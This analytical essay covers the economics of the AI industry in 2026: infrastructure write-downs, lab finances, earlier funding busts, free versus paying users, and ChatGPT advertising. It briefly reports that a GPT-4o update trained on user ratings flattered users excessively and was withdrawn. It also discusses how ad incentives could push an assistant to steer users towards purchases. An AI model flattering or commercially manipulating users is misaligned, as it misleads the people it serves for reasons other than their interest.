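The research firm Gartner thinks companies may have to write down $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). In a write-down, the owner records that an asset is worth less than it cost, but the asset keeps working.

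| Asset | How long it lasts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | About six years in Google's accounts | Electricity and repairs |
| Data-centre buildings and equipment | 7–40 years in Google's accounts | Maintenance and a power connection |
| Trained models | Indefinitely, but their knowledge goes out of date | Chips to run on |
| Published methods | Indefinitely | People who can apply them |
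| Research teams | Perhaps months without pay | Salaries and computing |
| Unfinished data centres | As long as permits and power agreements hold | Money to finish them |

Most of today's chips are new, so existing computing capacity would shrink very little at first. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in the world's capacity over the past year. If capacity had grown at that rate for several years, 62% of it would be less than a year old and 85% less than two years old. If everyone then stopped buying chips and each chip lasted six years, 85% of the capacity would still be running after four years, and that 85% would wear out over the next two. If chips lasted only three years, 85% would remain after one year and none after three.

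The six-year useful life is an accounting assumption, and an owner may retire a chip earlier because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. But in a bust, fewer new chips would appear, so old ones would stay competitive for longer.

Some methods could be lost, because the leading labs no longer publish much of what they learn. The rest is in their code and their employees' heads. If a lab closed, rivals could hire its best people, and much of that knowledge would move with them. Other employees would leave the field. Some researchers might do more original work without pressure to release the next product, though they would have less computing power.

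Many planned data centres might never be finished, even without a collapse. Parekh cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of planned US projects are credible. Developers or officials have delayed, withdrawn or blocked at least 47 large projects in 2026. A nearly complete building with a power connection would sell after a crash, but a plot of land with no power connection yet might not.

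### Cheap computing for the labs that are left

Some people expect a bust to hurt the owners of data centres while helping the surviving labs. A lab can cut its research spending within months, but a cloud company has already paid for its chips and needs years of rent to recover the money. If labs cut back together, chip rents could fall almost to the cost of running the chips.

After a funding collapse, chips already installed could rent for very little. A gigawatt powers about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip costs 20 cents an hour, compared with about $4.30 an hour for the full cost of the chip and its data centre. An owner with no better offer would lose less by renting the chip out for $1 an hour than by switching it off. At that price, a lab could run about four times as many experiments on the same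 budget.

But many labs couldn't get those prices because they have signed long contracts. Anthropic, for example, has promised three cloud companies at least $276 billion. If rents halved, it would pay twice the market price for that computing, while a new lab or a university could rent at the lower rate.

An Oracle project in New Mexico suggests how firmly such contracts can bind. When the site's power supply ran late, Oracle invoked a clause that excuses a company from its obligations when events are beyond its control. People familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would have to pay its rent even if the site never got electricity, 董 reports.

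A lab in serious trouble would have more bargaining power. US bankruptcy law lets a company reject contracts it can no longer afford, so a cloud company might accept half the agreed rent rather than lose the customer. The cloud company and its lenders would then bear the loss.

Computing is not cheap yet. Moody's expects demand for it to stay strong in 2027, with shortages of chips and electricity making data centres slower and more expensive to build.

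### Who could go on paying

The biggest technology companies could pay for most of their current investment without outside money. The six companies in Moody's forecast generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, and Moody's expects them to spend $800 billion on capital projects this year. Without borrowing or selling shares, they would have to cut that spending by about a fifth. A budget of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to shrink by more than a third, unless their cash flow grew. But $644 billion is over two and a half times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects in 2024.

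The companies could probably keep borrowing for some time too. The rating agency S&P believes they have more AI-related liabilities than anyone now knows, but its leading analyst for the sector sees no need to lower their ratings (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). Moody's expects most of them to cope with more debt, and thinks the greater risk is to the banks and funds that lend to data-centre developers.

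Microsoft still has positive free cash flow. Its operations generated almost $183 billion in its last financial year, slightly more than the $170 billion it plans to spend in 2026. It would have less to spend if OpenAI, one of its biggest customers, failed.

Google spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the quarter, partly because of a European fine and a stock of chips for sale. It could have closed the gap by cutting capital expenditure by 18%. It also has a leading lab, Google DeepMind, and designs its own chips.

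**Amazon** depends more than Google does on outside labs, above all Anthropic, to fill its data centres.

Meta has large advertising profits, but it says its AI product Muse takes a lot of computing to run, and it is counting on a tenfold improvement in efficiency over the next year.

Contracts would stop these companies from cutting spending quickly. By the middle of 2026, the companies in Moody's forecast, excluding CoreWeave, had committed to $2.8 trillion of future spending, including $1 trillion for data-centre leases that hadn't started. In a crash, these commitments would hurt shareholders but keep new computing capacity arriving for a while.

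ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also have income from advertising, games or online shopping. The research firm TrendForce expects Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to have combined capital expenditure of $957 billion in 2026 (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Subtracting Moody's figure for the American companies leaves roughly $160 billion for the four Chinese ones, though TrendForce and Moody's may count capital expenditure differently. Smaller labs such as Z.ai, which has spent far more on research than it earns, would need backing from a rich company or the state.

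Governments could rescue a single lab much more easily than they could fund the whole boom. Five technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026, not far below the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. OpenAI's adjusted loss was running at about $44 billion a year in the third quarter, or 4% of the defence budget. Political support for a rescue might be harder to find than the money, given how many Americans have just voted to restrict data centres.

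#### A lab that lives on its sales

Independent labs could also pay for a lot of computing themselves. In a discussion of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, one commenter estimated that even in a bubble, a company could still have 2–4 gigawatts of training compute by 2030, plus the same amount for inference. The commenter thought $40–80 billion of annual revenue should cover both.

The calculation assumes that a gigawatt of computing costs $10 billion a year and that the lab spends all its revenue on it. If costs are higher, the lab can afford less computing.

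| Assumptions, with revenue of $40–80 billion | All computing | Training, if it gets half |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion per gigawatt, no other costs | 4–8 gigawatts | 2–4 gigawatts |
| $15 billion per gigawatt, no other costs | 2.7–5.3 gigawatts | 1.3–2.7 gigawatts |
| $15 billion per gigawatt, 20% of revenue on staff and other costs | 2.1–4.3 gigawatts | 1.1–2.1 gigawatts |

So the estimate is probably about double what it should be, but even 1.1 gigawatts is over three times the 300 megawatts that could train one of the largest models of spring 2026 in three months. A real lab would need some of the 1.1 gigawatts for experiments, though.

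The revenue has arrived four years earlier than expected. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion by the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's was about $40 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic kept spending 58% of its revenue on computing, and about 73% of that computing budget on research, it could pay for about 2.2 gigawatts of R&D compute at $15 billion per gigawatt.

OpenAI is in a much weaker position because serving its users may still take two-thirds of its revenue. That would leave about $13 billion a year, enough for 0.9 gigawatts if it had no staff to pay. A crash could also reduce both companies' sales, since some of their customers are start-ups that depend on venture capital.

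The commenter thought Google could survive in reasonable shape and choose among failed rivals' researchers and nearly finished data centres. Google spent $51 billion on capital projects in the third quarter alone, so it could pay for a programme of this size without much trouble.

### Two earlier collapses

#### AI research in the 1970s and late 1980s

AI has lost funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and public funding then ended at all but a few British universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA spent about $3 million a year on getting computers to understand speech, but it ended the programme in 1976 and did not fund a successor. IBM continued working on a statistical approach to speech, which later became standard.

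The second collapse hit companies as well as universities. In the 1980s, businesses bought expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, and often ran them on expensive computers built for the purpose. The market for that hardware, worth about $500 million a year, collapsed in 1987 as ordinary workstations became good enough. DARPA cut its AI spending around the same time. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired.

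Research on neural networks, the method behind today's models, continued. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. By the late 1990s, later versions of that system were reading over 10% of the cheques written in the United States.

These episodes suggest that ideas can survive a funding collapse, since a few places kept them alive until money returned, but they give less reason to expect progress to keep its pace. LeCun's network had about 10,000 parameters, and one workstation could train it in three days, so a small group could stay at the front of the field even when funding was scarce. A group with that kind of budget couldn't train anything close to a leading model now.

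In the 1970s, a few officials could end much of AI research because their agencies paid for it. Today Anthropic and OpenAI together sell well over $100 billion of AI a year, so a similar collapse would require customers to leave as well as investors.

#### Telecoms after 2000

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but some investors believed it was doubling every few months. By most estimates, less than a tenth of the long-distance fibre in the United States was in use when the companies began to fail.

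Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 after spending about $15 billion on its network, and new investors bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July with over $100 billion in assets, the largest US bankruptcy at the time. Capital spending by American telecoms companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003.

The cables stayed in the ground. Level 3, a rival that survived, bought Global Crossing in 2011. Google was looking for unused fibre by 2005, the year YouTube started, and cheap capacity later helped make video streaming affordable. Other companies used the networks for a fraction of what lenders and shareholders had paid to build them.

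AI chips would not stay useful that long. Fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip bought just before a crash would be near the end of its six-year life by the time a future buyer like Google looked for cheap equipment. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, but they account for only about a third of Google's spending on technical infrastructure.

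AI companies also differ from the telecoms companies in having customers for what they have built. Cloud companies were still short of computing capacity in October 2026, whereas most of the fibre had never carried any traffic. But Parekh puts AI investment at 3.6% of US economic output, compared with a peak of 1.1% for the internet and telecoms and 2.2% for the railways. A bust of similar severity would therefore do more damage to the wider economy.

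### How long a crash might delay advanced AI

In 2024 Benjamin Todd argued that AI shares could easily crash and that a crash would modestly delay advanced AI. Nvidia's shares had lost more than half their value several times, and option prices implied about a 15% chance that they would do so again within a year. Todd calculated that spending on chips would make sense only if sales of AI software reached hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. Investors might sell their shares if software sales merely failed to double in a year. He guessed that a 50% fall in AI shares might delay transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by a couple of years.

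Since then, sales have grown faster than in Todd's warning case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than doubled in 2026, but AI shares still fell, largely because of politics and the cost of data centres. Investment has roughly tripled from its 2024 level, and the companies now borrow much more of the money. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that large technology companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice as much as last year. A crash could now cut more investment and frighten more lenders than when Todd was writing.

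A two-year delay would still take a long slump. If halving the growth of computing halves the pace of progress, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, computing would have to grow at half its normal rate for four years. A bust as deep as the one in telecoms might cause that. The 2026 sell-off probably won't, unless the cuts after 2027 are much larger than analysts now expect.

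## How cheap and free access steers research

Cheap access affects what labs build even while investors keep subsidizing it. Free users take up chips that researchers could use, and they give labs a reason to make models that are cheap to run. They also provide feedback, and some later subscribe. But free use is a poor guide to what people value, so labs that follow it may put research into products that few would pay for.

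### Free users and the supply of chips

A lab can use the same chips to train models, run experiments or answer users. When it can't get more chips quickly, serving users leaves fewer for research. Free use also brings in no money to buy more chips later, as paid use does.

The table combines Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three labs with figures for OpenAI and for Anthropic's latest half-year.

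| Lab and period | R&D compute | Inference | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | $8.8 billion | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | about $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 73% |
| Minimax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

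Minimax and Z.ai have high research shares mostly because they sell so little. Anthropic's research share rose while its sales multiplied, so serving many paying customers doesn't have to lower that share.

Free use takes more computing away from research. OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference for free users in 2025, roughly a fifth of its computing. Giving that computing to researchers would have increased OpenAI's R&D compute, projected at $9 billion, by about 44%. By Whitfill and colleagues' equations, that would eventually make its models' time horizons a little under 40% longer, equal to about three months of progress at 2025's pace. The true gain is probably smaller, because OpenAI's total research spending that year turned out higher than Epoch AI had estimated. The calculation also ignores what OpenAI gained from its free users.

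In spring 2026 computing capacity was so scarce that some companies restricted their customers. Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-fee plans to run OpenClaw, a popular agent made by another developer, and told them to pay by the token. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, explained that the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that GitHub Copilot was also limiting less profitable individual users to keep capacity for businesses, though OpenAI was not.

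Heavy users on cheap plans lost out in these cases, and research apparently didn't, given Anthropic's 73% share in the same half-year.

### Models that are cheap to run

A lab with many free users can save money by spending more to train a model that costs less to run. Suppose Quill, the small lab from earlier, can reach the same level of ability with either of two models. The larger one costs $100 million to train and $6 per million tokens to run. The smaller one needs longer training, which costs $150 million, but it runs for $3 per million tokens. If Quill sells 10 trillion tokens a year, the savings from running the smaller model cover the extra $50 million in training after 20 months. If Quill also opens a free service that uses another 40 trillion tokens a year, they cover it after four months.

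Another way to get a cheaper model is distillation, in which a lab trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability. Labs can also use routing, in which software estimates how hard each question is and sends the easy ones to a small model. If 80% of questions go to a model that costs a tenth as much to run, the average cost per question falls by 72%. ChatGPT had such a router when GPT-5 came out.

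These techniques don't remove the need for large models. Distillation requires one to imitate, and a router needs somewhere to send the hard questions.

#### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller

OpenAI very likely used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the model before it, although each new generation had previously taken about 100 times as much as the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this mainly by a change in training methods, rather than by a decision to build a cheaper model for a mass audience.

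Most of the computing used to train a model once went to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, took about a hundredth as much. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more effective by teaching models to reason. With the new post-training, a model needed only about a tenth of the pre-training to match an older one. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

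OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, probably with better results. But post-training involves running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, which is slow and expensive with a large model, and good tasks take time to design. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

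Epoch AI mentions the cost of serving users only in a note. It thinks lower inference costs were probably another reason for the smaller model, but it isn't sure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that free users limit model size. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so it wasn't economising on research as a whole. Most of the increase must have gone to experiments and other work besides GPT-5's final training run.

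Cheap models are also useful for research. A lab whose model costs half as much to run can afford twice as many attempts at practice tasks in reinforcement learning, and twice as many runs of AI agents that carry out experiments. So some of the work that labs do to make free accounts affordable would be worth doing even without free users.

### What labs get from users

Labs use feedback from users to train their models. In April 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to help train an update to its model GPT-4o. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Ratings from a mass audience can evidently change a model's behaviour, but this change did not make the model more capable.

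Coding agents leave behind more useful data. A trace of an agent's work contains the request, every step the agent took and often the result of a test that shows whether the code runs. A long-serving engineer at Meta, quoted by Gergely, suspected that the company encouraged heavy AI use among its staff to get traces for training its next coding model. The engineer said that nobody had said this out loud, so it is a guess about motives. Even if the guess is right, the traces came from Meta's own employees using tokens Meta paid for, so the example doesn't show that a lab needs free users to get good data.

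The evidence is firmer that users help labs by bringing in money. A free user cost OpenAI about $5 in 2025. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. At OpenAI's 66% margin on paying users, about $158 of that is left after inference costs. Free access therefore pays for itself if about one free user in 30 becomes a subscriber for a year. But some of those people would have subscribed anyway, and others may not subscribe if the free account is good enough.

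Popular products may also help labs raise money. Sevilla and colleagues point out that even a model that never earns back its cost shows investors that a lab is making progress. This is plausible, but a lab doesn't seem to need a huge free audience to raise money. Anthropic has far fewer free users than OpenAI and has still raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its spending on computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, You reports, and by then its customers were paying for almost all of it.

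### When the user doesn't pay

Economists often measure how much people value something by their willingness to pay, the most they would give to have it. Imagine one person who would pay 10 cents for a joke video that costs 80 cents to make, and another who would pay $50 for a software repair that costs $5. If both services are free, each person uses one, and a lab that counts requests would rate them as equally interested. If the lab charges what each service costs, only the second person keeps using the service.

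#### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026 several large companies created the same problem among their own staff by treating heavy use of AI as a sign of good work. Employees responded by using as many tokens as they could, which people called tokenmaxxing.

The best-known example was at Meta, where an employee independently built a leaderboard covering more than 85,000 colleagues, with titles like "Token Legend" for the heaviest users (Munis (2026)). The colleagues used a total of 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Engineers told Gergely that the top-ranked users were producing throwaway work and that careless AI-written code had contributed to outages. Meta took the leaderboard down soon after the press reported on it.

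Gergely calculates that those tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, or perhaps somewhat over $100 million with a discount. Even the lower figure may be too high, because American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March, according to Ramp. At that price, Meta's bill would have been about $70 million.

Other companies had similar trouble:

- **Microsoft.** One engineer, worried about looking like someone who used too little AI, had it prototype features and then threw them away. The engineer also asked it questions that the documentation already answered, though this was ten times slower than looking them up.
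- **Salesforce.** A tool showed staff the minimum they should spend, recently $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some looked up colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.
- **Amazon.** Staff ran trivial tasks to climb an internal ranking, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several thought their managers were watching it anyway.

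Heavy use can be worthwhile. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. The online shopping company Shopify also began with a leaderboard, but its head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were building, and its systems cut off anyone whose spending suddenly jumped. He learned more from looking at whose tokens were the most expensive, because those engineers tended to be doing difficult work.

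Tokenmaxxing differs from below-cost pricing because employers paid for the tokens, probably at prices well above the cost of inference, so the labs made money on the waste. But the employees using the tokens paid nothing and hoped to gain from using more. A lab that looked only at its sales could have mistaken this waste for strong demand and built products for it.

Most of the demand seems to have been real. By July, Meta and Amazon had dropped their token leaderboards, and Uber had capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee (Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter. Growth slowed, perhaps partly because some wasteful spending ended, but Anthropic's sales should have fallen if most of them had come from waste.

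#### What willingness to pay misses

Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. A patient with no savings might be able to pay only a few dollars for advice that saves their life, while a trading firm might pay thousands for a small advantage over a rival. Willingness to pay also leaves out effects on people other than the buyer, such as someone whose face appears in a fake video. People also can't judge a new tool before they try it, which is a good argument for giving everyone some free use.

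So a lab that dropped every unprofitable use would lose some very valuable ones. Willingness to pay does predict which uses would survive if investors stopped covering the difference between price and cost.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora is the best test of the worry that cheap entertainment takes resources away from research. OpenAI launched it on September 30, 2025, along with a new video model, Sora 2, and users made almost seven million videos a day in November. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the cost for the year at $250 million, assuming that the average video lasted ten seconds and cost about 80 cents to produce. That implies a cost of over $5 million a day at the peak.

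Forbes calculated that Sora cost $15 million a day, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). The Wall Street Journal later found that it cost about $1 million a day and reported that its users had fallen from about a million to under 500,000 (ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* (2026)). The drop in users explains some of the difference, but Forbes probably also assumed a much higher cost per video.

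In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, ending a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion. The app closed on April 26, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives September 24 as the API's closing date. OpenAI made the decision mainly to free up computing, saying that a "disciplined focus" on where it used computing would help it serve businesses and developers (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026)). The app was also losing users, and people in the industry told The Verge that its videos were worse than its competitors' (Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

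Sora can't have slowed OpenAI's research very much. Serving it cost $250 million, almost all of it in the last three months of 2025, when OpenAI spent at least $2 billion on R&D compute. That is at most about an eighth of the R&D compute spending for one quarter. At $1 million a day, serving Sora would have taken less than half a percent of what OpenAI spent in the third quarter of 2026. These figures leave out the cost of developing the video model and the other work its researchers could have done. But some of their work on Sora may still be useful, since OpenAI moved the team to simulating the physical world for robotics.

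Investors were still funding OpenAI when it closed Sora. That same month, it was adding $10 billion to a funding round that came to over $120 billion. A shortage of chips and the loss of business customers to Anthropic were enough to make it close Sora. Google and xAI kept developing their video models, and by October OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Plentiful funding may make such projects easier to restart.

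### The pull of paying customers

The opposing view is that paying customers pull research towards coding and long tasks, because that is what they buy. At a conference on November 4, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses now provide most of its revenue (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). This is a big change for OpenAI, which grew on consumer subscriptions. Brockman described the first half of the year as difficult. Business sales then overtook consumer sales after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, a product for offices (吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*).

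Anthropic made the same bet earlier. Claude Code was already bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls it the biggest cause of the company's growth. According to Sacra, 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 came from about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000, and $2.2 million on average. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230.

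These customers reward better models. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That figure may overstate how much customers care about each improvement, since some may have just moved to Anthropic's new default model. Still, a lab that stopped releasing better models would put most of its sales at risk.

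Sales are only indirect evidence of what researchers work on. To estimate how OpenAI divided its staff between running products and research, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% worked on products because about 40% of its computing went to running them. They acknowledge that the real split is uncertain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their computing. A breakdown of both chips and staff by product would settle much of this argument.

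Research progress may also shape what customers buy. Coding suits reinforcement learning, so models might have improved quickly at it regardless of who was paying, and businesses then bought them because they had become useful. Labs also want coding agents for their own use. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company's core business plan is to build AI that helps build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A lab with that plan would work on coding even if its customers preferred videos, but customers' money lets it do far more of that work.

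Demand from businesses affects companies differently. Google and Meta can pay for consumer AI out of their advertising profits, and Sevilla and colleagues describe Meta's aim as making AI friends "too cheap to meter". OpenAI still has to pay for hundreds of millions of free users, and has started looking to advertisers for some of the money.

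## How advertising could change what is built

Advertising could affect how a chatbot treats its users and what a lab's researchers work on. In experiments, sponsored answers swayed people who mostly didn't notice the sponsorship, but there is no public evidence that ChatGPT's ads do this. There is much less evidence that ads influence which capabilities labs pursue, and OpenAI's ads still bring in too little money to have much influence.

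### How ads came to ChatGPT

At Harvard in May 2024, Sam Altman said "I hate ads" and called them a last resort for OpenAI, according to SmarterX. He thought ads set a company's interests against its users'. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* traces how he changed his mind. In March 2025 he preferred the idea of a 2% fee on things people bought after researching them in ChatGPT, with no payments for placement. By mid-2025 he was "not totally against" ads. Later he said he had found and bought many things through Instagram ads, and that OpenAI could probably make an ad product that was good for users.

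OpenAI also needed the money. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that OpenAI projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI announced the ads on January 16, 2026 and began testing them on February 9 with American adults on free accounts or the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads.

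OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules:

- Ads don't influence answers. They appear below the answer, with a label.
- Advertisers can't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads.
- During the test, users under 18 see no ads, and no ads appear near topics such as health or politics.
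- OpenAI does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

The rules keep ads out of answers, but OpenAI still uses conversations to choose ads. It matches them to the current topic and to the user's past chats and reactions to earlier ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). People with free accounts can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

In February, OpenAI's advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. By the end of August, they could aim ads at chosen audiences and track what people did after clicking. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns by then paid for clicks or aimed at outcomes such as sales. This gives OpenAI a stronger interest in whether its users buy things, though it doesn't break the rules.

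### What the ads bring in

According to the same announcement, ad revenue was $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives later figures from OpenAI's finance chief. The table compares these figures with total revenue. The August total is based on the third-quarter accounts, and the late November total of about $50 billion is from Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

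| Date in 2026 | Ad revenue, annualised | Total revenue, annualised | Share from ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August | $1 billion | about $40 billion | 2.5% |
| Before the holiday shopping season | $2 billion | about $50 billion | 4% |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion | about $50 billion | 6% |

The last figure may not hold, because advertisers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday. If ad sales rose steadily between these dates, they will total roughly $0.9 billion in 2026, or 2–3% of the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI projects. That is close to the $1 billion that OpenAI had planned to earn from free users, according to an internal document. It is less than the "low billions" that someone close to the company predicted in January (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

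In January, Sevilla and colleagues estimated for Epoch AI that ads could add $2–15 billion a year. They multiplied ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users by OpenAI's projected revenue per free user, which was $2 in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030. The range therefore reflects OpenAI's hopes, and its upper end is for 2030. At the post-Cyber Monday rate, ads bring in about $3 a year per user. A free user cost about $5 to serve in 2025, so if that cost hasn't changed much, ads cover a little over half of it.

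OpenAI's ad revenue is small compared with its losses. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss at $13.5 billion for the latest quarter, which is larger than the adjusted loss. Ad revenue of $3 billion a year is $750 million a quarter, or about 6% of that operating loss. Even $15 billion a year would cover only about 28% of it.

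Growth also depends on whether the ads work. OpenAI cites an online shop that made $3 in sales for every dollar it spent on ads. That is profitable only if the shop keeps more than a third of its sales after paying for the goods. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion.

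### What rivals have decided

Anthropic refuses to put ads in Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something. The user might not be able to tell which motive led to a recommendation. Anthropic argues that even ads kept apart from the answer would give it an incentive to get people to spend more time with Claude, when the most useful conversation might be short. It also expects ad incentives to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on ads.

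Anthropic accepts that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It promises to explain its reasons if it reconsiders. Refusing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use.

Google is moving towards ads in its chatbot. In January it said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, although it already showed them in the AI summaries above its search results. It has since tested ads in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google DeepMind advertised in December for an engineering director to build ads for the Gemini app, using context from several messages to work out what someone might buy. Google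 then made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the work. Dergarabedian (2026) writes in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* that Google wants to offset slower growth in its advertising business.

Meta can profit from conversations without showing ads in them. In December 2025 it began using what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the European Union or Britain. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's Grok. OpenAI's rules forbid payments that affect answers.

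### What an ad pays for

Because a subscription's fee is flat, a lab saves money when subscribers use the service less, though they must still find it worth renewing. An ad earns money when someone sees it, clicks on it or buys something, so a lab that sells ads benefits from users' attention, their intention to buy and information that helps it choose the right ad for them.

Suppose a free user of Quill, the small lab from earlier, sends 100 messages a month, and each costs 0.4 cents to answer. Ten of the messages are about something the user might buy, and Quill shows an ad with each of those. The user clicks on 2% of the ads, and advertisers pay $1 per click.

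| Change | Monthly ad revenue | Monthly inference cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | $0.40 | –$0.20 |
| The user sends twice as many messages | $0.40 | $0.80 | –$0.40 |
| Twice as many of the 100 messages are about shopping | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0 |
| Quill knows the user better, and clicks double | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0 |

Quill loses more money when the user sends more messages, because its ads earn less than its answers cost. It has more to gain from steering conversations towards shopping or from learning about the user. If answers cost 0.1 cents each, Quill would make 10 cents a month from this user, and doubling the messages would double the profit. Social networks have always been in that position, since showing someone another post costs almost nothing.

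Extra use probably still costs OpenAI more than it brings in from ads, so keeping its promise not to optimise for time spent costs the company little for now. Keeping it will cost more if ad revenue grows and inference gets cheaper. Time spent can also bring in revenue without ads, because people who use a free product a lot may be more likely to subscribe.

### When to show an ad and when to sell a subscription

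A lab that sells both ads and subscriptions has to decide which free users to show ads to. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model that decision one question at a time:

1. A free user asks a question, and the lab answers with or without an ad. Both answers cost the same to produce.
2. The user reads the answer or goes elsewhere. The ad earns money only if the user stays to read.
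3. Each ad-free answer adds to the user's good experience of the product, which makes them more likely to stay. Each ad adds to their exposure to ads, which makes them more likely to leave.
4. When the user's good experience reaches a certain level, they subscribe, and the lab earns the fee minus the cost of serving them.

The lab does best if it shows an ad only when:

**expected ad revenue ≥ future value lost by showing the ad**

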